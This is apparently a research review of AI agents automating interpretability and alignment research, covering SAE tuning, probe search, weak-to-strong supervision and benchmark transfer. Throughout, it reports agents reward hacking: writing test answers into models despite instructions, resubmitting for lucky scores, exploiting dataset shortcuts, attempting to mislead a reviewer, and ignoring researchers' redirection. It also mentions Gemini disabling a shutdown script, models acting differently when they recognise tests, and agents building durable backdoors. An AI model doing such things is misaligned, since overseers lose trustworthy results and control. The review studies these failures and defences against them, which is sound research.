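One possible reason comes from the theory of the classical algorithm, in which corrections must be smaller when the directions overlap more, or they overshoot. Latents that are active together in a language model may overlap much more than SynthSAEBench's features, which have nearly random directions. Nobody seems to have tested this.

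SAEBench gave Chanin conflicting results. For example, TPP went up while SCR went down. Two months later, he concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody should use either metric to evaluate SAEs, so the conflict is probably weak evidence about Claude's changes. Testing one change properly requires several training seeds and several levels of L0, which Chanin estimated would cost more than $1,000. Testing the five changes separately would therefore cost more than $5,000, and testing how they work together would add to that.

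As of December 2026, no published test seems to show that the changes help on language models. A later version of the benchmark paper, for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still reports a best F1 of about 0.88 for any SAE and does not include Claude's encoder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results should carry over because the benchmark reproduces known findings about existing designs. But people developed those designs without the benchmark, while Claude spent two days tuning its encoder to it. A correlation that holds for independently developed designs can easily fail for one selected for its score. Their paper also describes the benchmark more cautiously as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on easy artificial data has little hope of working on a real model. This use is much safer because it only requires trusting the benchmark's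 bad scores.

Chanin thinks it would not be Claude's fault if the changes failed to transfer to language models, because he asked for higher F1 and MCC on one benchmark and got them. This seems fair. It also means better agents would not have helped much, since neither Claude nor Chanin had an easy and reliable way to test whether a change worked on a language model.

### Claude's mistakes

Chanin compares Claude to a very fast, very smart master's student who needs some guidance. Claude never got bored while waiting an hour for a result, which Chanin finds hard, but it was too confident about what its experiments meant.

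In one sprint, a bug in Claude's code meant the experiment tested nothing, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running, and Claude found the bug and repeated the sprint.

Ideas that a loop wrongly rejects are harder to catch than false gains, because nobody has a reason to look at them again. If the loop wrongly keeps a change, later experiments build on it and somebody may notice that it does nothing. A busy supervisor who reads only the best results would miss the wrongly rejected ideas. Chanin does not say how many of the other rejected ideas he checked.

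Claude also tended to keep building on whatever had worked first. In each sprint it could see the reports from earlier ones, and Chanin thinks this narrowed its ideas. He had to push it to try something completely different. He suggests hiding the old reports or holding a separate session just to produce ideas.

### Were the gains only noise?

A researcher on the AlphaEvolve probe study, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that Chanin seemed to be optimizing directly against his evaluation. Because agents can try far more ideas than people, the commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise. One example was the probe study, which attributed a large early improvement to random seeds. The commenter added that the last improvement in one of Andrej Karpathy's automated runs was a change of random seed.

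Chanin agreed that his experiment probably had a lot of this too, and advised against assuming that the changes help on language models. But he thought automated research would be worthwhile even if 90% of its findings were noise, as long as the other 10% were insightful.

Chanin may have conceded too much about noise, because F1 is steady on this benchmark. The more serious worry is that Claude's changes suit one artificial model. SynthSAEBench generates new samples for every run, so Claude could not exploit quirks in a fixed test set, but the 16,384 features and the rules that govern them stayed the same. Chanin suspected this too and planned to build artificial models with different properties. A reader suggested having a second Claude look for settings on which the new methods fail.

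Whether one real finding in ten is enough depends on how much time and money it takes to identify it. On SynthSAEBench, a retest takes 20 minutes. On language models, checking ten candidates would cost more than $10,000 at Chanin's price, and the noise in SAEBench might still keep researchers from identifying the real one.

Kramár and colleagues were in a better position because they tested their cyber-attack probes on prompts that they had not used for training or validation. The test prompts also came from different sources, so a probe could not do well just by learning patterns specific to one dataset. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the words in a prompt, and searched for designs with lower error on the validation data. The table compares its final design with the starting point and with the team's best hand-designed probe. The overall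 error combines nine error rates and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Test result | Attention probe (start) | AlphaEvolve | Best hand-designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.50% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 1.73% |
| Attacks missed in long conversations | 35.91% | 32.05% | 22.01% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 11.28% | 3.58% |
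| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.85% |

AlphaEvolve's gain persisted in testing, though it was smaller than in validation. In simulated repeats of the whole comparison, its probe beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time. The probe performed about as well as the team's own best designs.

Most of the improvement came on very long prompts. The attention probe's average dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. AlphaEvolve learned to use the highest-scoring word instead, an idea the team had also found. Later in the run, its programs became stranger, with comments about "Holographic Attention". The team attributes this to a prompt that asked for crazy ideas.

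The row on jailbreaks gives results that the team had left out of the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. AlphaEvolve's final probe missed more than four times as many jailbreaks as the probe it started from, and an earlier AlphaEvolve design missed 42%. The overall error still fell, so the extra misses are visible only in the separate figures.

The test was not perfectly clean, because AlphaEvolve's validation score included some long prompts of a kind that the study otherwise reserved for testing, and its probe improved most on long prompts. As a check, Kramár and colleagues tried the design on another model, Gemma-2-9B, and on public datasets from the collection that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. Its median AUC was 0.983, against 0.951 for logistic regression, but the original attention probe also scored 0.983. So AlphaEvolve seems to have solved the problem of long prompts without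 finding a better probe in general. That result is still useful, and the team could describe it this precisely only because it had data that the search had mostly not used.

### Models for an agent to read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of loop to a different problem. AI agents increasingly analyse data for people, but they use statistical tools designed for human readers, which often produce charts that an agent can't easily read. The team wanted models that predict a number from a table of data and also print a description that an AI agent can understand.

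The interpretability score is the share of tests a language model passes when it has to work out a fitted model's behaviour from its printed description alone. In one example the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third column that has no effect. A fitted linear model prints y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and the language model has to predict the output for x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which is 5.97. In other tests it has to say which column matters most, or what input would produce a given output. As with the autointerp score, a language model uses a description to predict behaviour, but here the right answers come from a known formula or from running the fitted model.

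The agents were two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In each round, the agent edited one file of code, measured the resulting model's prediction error on 65 datasets and its score on 43 tests, and recorded both. The team had written 200 tests and held back the other 157. Nine runs produced 467 models.

Existing methods trade accuracy against readability. Of the 16 that the team tried, TabPFN, a neural network for tables, predicted best but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but was among the weaker predictors. HingeEBM, one of the agents' models, passed 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. When the team tried 103 of the new models on 16 datasets that were not used in the loop, the best still combined accuracy and readability better than existing methods did.

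### Printing the answers

The agents could see the 43 tests, and the team told them in the prompt not to write out the answers. Some agents' models still printed the test answers as part of the description, which is reward hacking. These models scored well on the visible tests and much worse on the held-out ones. The problem was worst in the run with Codex at its highest effort setting.

Singh and colleagues excluded the models with suspiciously large gaps between visible and held-out scores, then found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores across the remaining 228. They take this as evidence that most of the models' visible scores were genuine. The correlation is somewhat inflated, because excluding the models whose two scores disagree most is bound to raise it. Even at face value, it means that the visible score accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the held-out score.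 The best models did well on the held-out scores, which is better evidence than the correlation.

Some of the models that passed have a subtler problem. In eight of the ten that the team examined closely, the agent had optimised the description separately from the model. HingeEBM, for instance, prints one slope for each column but makes its predictions with a more complicated formula, so a reader of the printout learns about a simplified version of the model. The tests catch this only when the two versions differ noticeably at a point that some test checks. The simplification may be harmless for a quick analysis, but it would matter a lot to someone reading the description to find out whether the model treats a small group of people differently.

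The scores also depended somewhat on which language model took the tests, which was GPT-4o in the main runs. When the team repeated tests with the newer GPT-5.4, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83. But GPT-5.4 was stricter, and HingeEBM passed only 50% of them. GPT-4o had sometimes guessed when the description did not contain the answer, and some of its guesses were right.

### Gains on a separate task

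The team then tested whether the new models were useful for data analysis. BLADE is a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Four AI agents answered the questions with standard statistical tools, and again with a package containing ten of the new models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the experts' analysis and graded it for correctness, completeness and clarity.

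Average grades rose by 72.5% for GitHub's Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.0% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.3% for Claude Code and 7.9% for Codex. Every agent improved on all 13 datasets. In a study of mortgage lending in Boston, HingeEBM's printed slopes showed a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's grade rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

Drawing an agent's attention to a package might itself make the agent work harder, so the team repeated the experiment with the same prompt but pointed the agents to one of two older packages. Changes in the two Copilot agents' grades ranged from −2.4% to +3.4%. Codex gained just under 3%, so more than a third of its improvement with the new models may have come from the prompt.

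Some doubts remain about why the package helped and by how much. GPT-4o had also taken the interpretability tests during the search, so a bias toward a certain style of description could have raised scores both then and in the final comparison. The comparison also lacks an important baseline, standard models with printouts rewritten for an AI reader. If much of the benefit comes from clearer text, rewriting the printouts would be a simpler way to get it. Still, the package helped, whereas Chanin could not show that Claude's changes helped at all.

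### Why this search ended better

Singh and colleagues optimised a score very close to what they wanted. It measures how well a language model can reason about a model from its description, and their intended user is an AI agent that does the same. Chanin wanted better SAEs for language models, but his score measures how well an SAE recovers artificial features. Wherever artificial data differed from language model data, the search could find changes that raised the score without improving SAEs for language models.

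Checking was also much cheaper. Anyone can run a fitted formula on any input, so the team could write 157 extra tests without needing people to label anything. BLADE already came with expert answers. The team estimates that repeating all of its Claude Code experiments would cost $300 (three months of a $100 subscription), less than a third of what Chanin would have paid to test one change to an SAE.

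The agents that Singh and colleagues used were no more trustworthy than Chanin's. Claude followed Chanin's instructions and reported its results in good faith, as far as he could tell, while some of the other agents ignored an explicit instruction and wrote the answers into their models. Those models did limited damage because the team had tests the agents had never seen and read the code when the scores disagreed.

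Doing the same for language models is much harder. The tables in this study had at most 50 columns and 1,000 rows, and a useful description of a fitted model can be a few lines long. Researchers can check a description of an SAE latent by running the latent on new text, but that only confirms when the latent is active, not whether the language model itself uses the concept. They have no formula to look up to find that out.

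## Does the same happen in other automated alignment research?

Agents have raised scores quickly in other alignment research too, and their gains have carried over to new tests more often than Chanin could show for Claude's changes to SAEs. Three projects published between April and August 2026 had agents work on alignment problems, and a fourth, from September, had an agent rewrite the code of research agents. In all four, some agents raised a score without achieving what the researchers wanted.

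### Learning from a weaker teacher

People will find it hard to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

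PGR = (A_student − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak)

A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, A_student is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and A_ceiling is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between A_weak and A_ceiling.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The student model, about eight times the size of its teacher, had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

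Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their PGR was still almost three times the human result.

The 0.97 is probably too high. Agents could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit and use the scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become validation data. To see whether the ideas worked elsewhere, they applied two of them to mathematics and coding, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The top-scoring idea reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the best human-tuned result.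 The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the student's guesses before any training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, combines that estimate with the student's own guess by Bayes' rule, and trains on the corrected labels. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its guesses in too crude a way. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR on the chat data as 0.78, so the idea that scored 0.97 apparently never had a production trial. One failed trial of a lower-scoring idea is weak evidence against the agents' work, but there is still no evidence that any of it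 helps a production model.

### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

Wen and colleagues had the agents search on chat data because the mathematics and coding data were too easy to exploit. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In coding, the team had mixed solutions from several language models to hide any one model's style. One agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups were usually correct. Other agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

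Some agents also picked random seeds that happened to score well. In the most extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the system, but agents found new tricks after the patches.

Repeated submission inflates scores, but limiting submissions worked only when the limits were very severe, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to the same tricks. This is expected for dataset shortcuts, because an agent can find them by studying data it already has and needs only one submission to benefit. Limits reduce the gain from lucky seeds, but an agent can get much of that gain in a few tries.

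An ordinary held-out test did not catch the shortcuts either. Wen and colleagues included harder test questions, some from a different source, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too, apparently because the questions contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards.

### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

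*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, followed much of this advice. The study had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card.

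The agents climbed three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the team computed the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed, then combined the shares with a geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n)^(1/n)

Here c₁ to c_n are the shares for the n benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%. If a method makes no progress on even one benchmark, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling at another.

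Chen and colleagues also blocked the shortcuts they knew about. Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. Before each run, they had to describe their method in a short paper. A monitor, itself a copy of Claude, compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. For each failure, the researchers also hid one more benchmark under a separate user account and never gave the agents a score on it.

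The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But some of the hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. For example, the hidden test for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized for.

The team also audited the agents' methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained. The team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit, but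 nothing in these runs had selected for good Petri scores, so Petri is a cleaner test than the benchmark.

### What happened with only one benchmark

Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports what happened when agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark. One group worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was trying to improve. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

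Three groups then worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods, and every group raised its score on its own benchmark. On the three measures that each group had not optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

Using a single benchmark also made it easy to score well by refusing, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, a separate check rejected some methods for refusing too many harmless requests. Those methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods that passed the check closed 28.6%.

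Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the climb may have brought little. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard:

| Method's position | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
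| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. This would be expected if gains in the upper half came mostly from fitting the benchmarks, but four methods per failure are too few to tell, and the team leaves the question open.

### Luck, and a comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The researchers would probably have avoided many of those zeros if they had been able to run even a few experiments.

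The team adds that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. We can estimate the bias by supposing that there are four benchmarks of 200 questions each and that the untrained model gets half of them right. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top scorer would appear, by luck, to close about nine percentage points more of the gap than it really did. That is small compared with the 82% the winner closed for deception, but it would be a third of the result for sycophancy. The true bias is probably smaller, because the methods did differ in quality and were all tested on the same questions.

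### What the capability check let through

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, so the team tested every method on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It disqualified a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With about 200 questions per test, a method's score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points without disqualifying it.

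Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise would not normally lower all ten scores. Anthropic nevertheless announced that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues also wrote "preserving general capability" in an early version of the paper, but later changed it to "largely preserving".

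An agent searching for a higher score tends to go right up to the limit a check sets. In a separate week-long run, 12 agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten harmful behaviours at once, and a check rejected versions that refused more harmless requests than the original. The best accepted version scored 21.61 and only just passed the check, while the best rejected version scored 48.02 but refused many more harmless requests.

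The agents in that run optimized Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The same problem affects the study's most striking result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's training closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the 65% comes from the same audit used to pick the best of more than 50 attempts.

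### How many agents cheated?

Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fit more than one category). One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

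The true number could be higher. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well language models find reward hacks in 169 long research transcripts, most of which contained hacks the team had planted. The best model scored an F1 of about 0.65 at identifying the offending commands. Chen and colleagues' monitor had the easier task of flagging whole transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning.

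### Playing the lottery with a noisy judge

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published three case studies of its own automated research. In each run, four to six Claude agents made a couple of hundred submissions. A hidden metric scored every submission, and a leaderboard showed the results. During the runs, the team copied agents' conversations and asked the copies what they were trying to achieve. A model then judged how well each answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intentions. Agents could lie when questioned, but many were surprisingly frank.

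In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The questioning showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public metric and was optimizing the hidden one directly. A third had decided that the hidden metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to get a lucky score.

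A more open-ended run went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers, and a language model graded it. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had found that the judge's grades were noisy and kept submitting the same text. When the researchers told them to do proper research, the agents prioritized their original instruction to maximize the score. One agent started collecting new data after a restart, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. A rerun with a different Claude model went much the same way. The team admits that asking for only one side of an argument may have encouraged this behaviour.

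Telling an agent that a hidden test is what counts may not be enough. One developer told Claude this in a hobby project on simplifying images, and the last 13 of Claude's 20 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

### The run with no score left to chase

Arcadia considers its third run by far the most successful, even though the run's metric failed at once. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, which would survive further training. Their early submissions already got the best possible score, so the agents designed harder tests themselves and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random further training does not remove. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed the problem and built stronger tests.

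Arcadia's explanation is that once the agents could no longer raise the score, they were free to pursue the goal it was meant to serve. This is plausible, but it rests on one task and one repeat. Harder versions of this task were also easy to think of, since anyone who wants a durable backdoor can test it against a stronger attack. The agents' descriptions of their work became very hard to follow as the run went on, which makes the team's verdict harder to check.

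Li and colleagues found that agents were poor at inventing tests without such guidance. They asked an agent to build a benchmark for other research agents and let it choose the subject. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on that benchmark, so it could hardly distinguish strong models. The score of 98 comes from a single run. When people specified in detail what to test and supplied source material, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. Arcadia's agents had a clear goal and only needed a harder way to test it, whereas this agent also had to decide what was worth measuring.

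### Selecting agents on a grade they can't see

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up a search in which reward hacking became less common. The search improves a research agent that does machine-learning engineering. This agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model to reach a target, and sees a public score for each attempt. A supervising agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the new version earns a higher private grade.

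The private grade is the average score of the research agent's final solutions on data it has never seen. If a rewrite makes the agent better at exploiting quirks in the public data, its public scores go up but its private grade does not, so the system discards the rewrite. An agent that stops at the highest public score lacks this check. Every version also gets the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using a larger one.

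Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The supervising agent saw the private grades, and the best of 100 noisy grades is partly luck, so the team also tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search.

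To measure reward hacking, the team had agents speed up small programs for graphics cards. The agents saw the result of an isolated speed test, and the team then put the programs into real training code to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an intermediate version and the human-built agent each in 39%, and the final version in 32%.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 would be barely statistically significant if the cases were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same program appears in several kinds of training code. The difference of three cases between the final version and the human-built agent could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether separating the scores caused the fall. One rewrite added a reminder to every coding prompt that a private test would decide the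 score, and that alone might have changed the agent's behaviour. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites were responsible.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues compared the same task with and without a held-out test. Agents wrote software to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts. When they were scored on data they could see, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each of three runs, largely to memorize answers, while Claude Code hard-coded none. The researchers then added a held-out test, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from each other. After that, Codex hard-coded no verse numbers, and its general method identified and divided verses better than Claude Code's. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear how much the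 held-out test contributed.

### Which gains carried over?

| Search | Metric | Number of measures | Held-out test | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin's SAE run | Match with artificial features | Two, on one benchmark | SAEs for language models | No clear result |
| Wen and colleagues | Performance gap recovered | One, on chat data | Mathematics and coding | One idea to both, one to mathematics only |
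| Chen and colleagues, main runs | Geometric mean of gaps closed | Three to five | Hidden benchmark, audits, larger models | All ten failures on the hidden benchmark, most audits |
| Chen and colleagues, reduced runs | Gap closed | One | Other benchmarks for the same failure | Little or none |
| Arcadia, concepts | Accuracy, with a minimum for coherence | Two | Hidden data, but agents saw the scores | Not reported |
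| Arcadia, backdoors | Survival of the backdoor and general ability | Two, with no room to improve | Agents built their own tests | Similar result in a rerun |
| Arcadia, blog post | A language model's grades | Several, from a noisy judge | None reported | Little new work to transfer |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Average private grade | Tasks of three kinds | Four outside benchmarks | Equalled or beat the human-built agent on all four |

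The evidence is strongest for using several measures. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of benchmarks but kept the loop and the target models the same, the gains stopped carrying over. But Wen and colleagues' best idea carried over to two new subjects after a search on a single measure, so several measures are not always necessary. Their chat test drew on four datasets, though, which may have helped.

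A hidden test reveals a bad method but does not stop agents from producing one. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark groups never saw the other benchmarks, and their methods failed on them. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, data hidden from the research agents also determined which versions were kept, so it could influence the search. Arcadia's metric used hidden data too, but agents saw the score of every submission and could keep submitting until one scored well by chance.

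Using several measures helps only if they measure the same thing. A model that resists jailbreaks better should score higher on every sound jailbreak benchmark. SAEBench's metrics hardly agreed on which of several similar SAEs was best, so an agent optimizing their geometric mean might find an SAE that balances the conflicting scores but is no better.

Four projects are too few to show which of these differences matter, because the successful searches differed from the others in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks and models with plenty of room to improve, which made success more likely. Arcadia chose its runs to illustrate particular lessons. Transfer also means something different in each row of the table, from a new set of questions to a new subject. The only direct comparisons between one benchmark and several cover two of the ten failures,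 with four groups of agents in the single-benchmark runs.

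## What should be tested before the work is handed to agents?

Chen and colleagues could give their agents several benchmarks for each failure because other researchers had already built tests for jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy. SAE researchers are worse off because most SAEBench scores can't distinguish between similar SAEs. An alternative is task-grounded evaluation, which compares an interpretability method with strong simple baselines on a downstream task. But SCR and TPP, the two least reliable scores in SAEBench, also came from a downstream task. Even a score based on a real task can be a bad target, so it needs testing before agents optimise it.

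### Why judge by tasks?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team now advises researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a "proxy task", which is a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

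Lower reconstruction error does not meet that condition. The team had hoped that SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, but says that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper it learned little about whether they could. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller but not zero. The team learned more from its test on harmful requests, where the result contradicted its prediction.

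The team's main example of a useful task comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. SAEs did not beat ordinary steering directions at this task. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot to Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

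The choice of baselines matters as much as the choice of task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, the DeepMind team began by reading the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. After the team added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. If nobody had tried these simpler methods first, a sophisticated tool that reached the same explanation would have looked like a success.

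Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

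These are reasons to want useful tools, but they don't show that tasks measure progress well. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for validating a final result but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. An agent that hill-climbs on a task, by contrast, uses it throughout the research. Lindsey uses tasks more like held-out tests, which is probably the better approach for automated work.

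### Tasks and their scores

One candidate task is to find a behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into a model. One team fine-tunes a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal try to discover it. The score is the share of investigations that name the right goal. The planted goal provides a known correct answer, which SAE research otherwise lacks. The investigators can't just train a probe, because they don't know what to look for.

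In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a version of this task to evaluate a new tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original activation. That objective doesn't require the description to be true or readable, so the tool could have failed as SAEs did. The team gave it to AI agents that had to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

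The planted cause was a tendency to produce responses that reward models score highly, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. Optimising reconstruction can therefore produce something useful, and a task not used in training is a good way to test whether it has. One weakness is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

The same tool also measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally treated an evaluation as a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The measured rate was still as high as 4% in ordinary use, so a rate of 6% on an evaluation would mean little without that control.

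Detecting harmful intent under distribution shift has a more familiar score. Researchers train a detector on some jailbreaks and test it on others. AUC is a convenient measure, but fixing the false-alarm rate and counting the attacks that get through is more informative for a monitor. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% sends 10,000 of them to review. The baseline is a linear probe on the raw activations. In Smith and colleagues' test, that probe was already nearly perfect. Agents would need harder data, because on the same data a bad SAE could score clearly below the probe, but a good one could hardly score above it.

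A third candidate is the task that SCR automates, which is to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier and score its accuracy on balanced data.

### How well do agents do interpretability?

A good task won't help much if the agents can't interpret their own experiments. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAEScientist-Bench* with ten AI agents and 20 concepts, including Portuguese, tax filing and descriptions of clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to find the best of 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and see which latents they activated before submitting one latent.

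The benchmark compares that latent with one that human experts had chosen, using texts and prompts the agent never saw. It has three scores:

- Rank measures how prominent the latent is among all the latents active on texts about the concept. The formula is 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp), where r_f is the average position of the agent's latent and r_exp that of the experts' latent. Equal positions give 100.
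- Activation measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. It is 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), so guessing gives 0.
- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when the latent's direction is added. GPT-4o rates the output from 0 to 4, and the benchmark subtracts the rating for no steering or for a random direction, whichever is higher. It then rescales the difference to 100.

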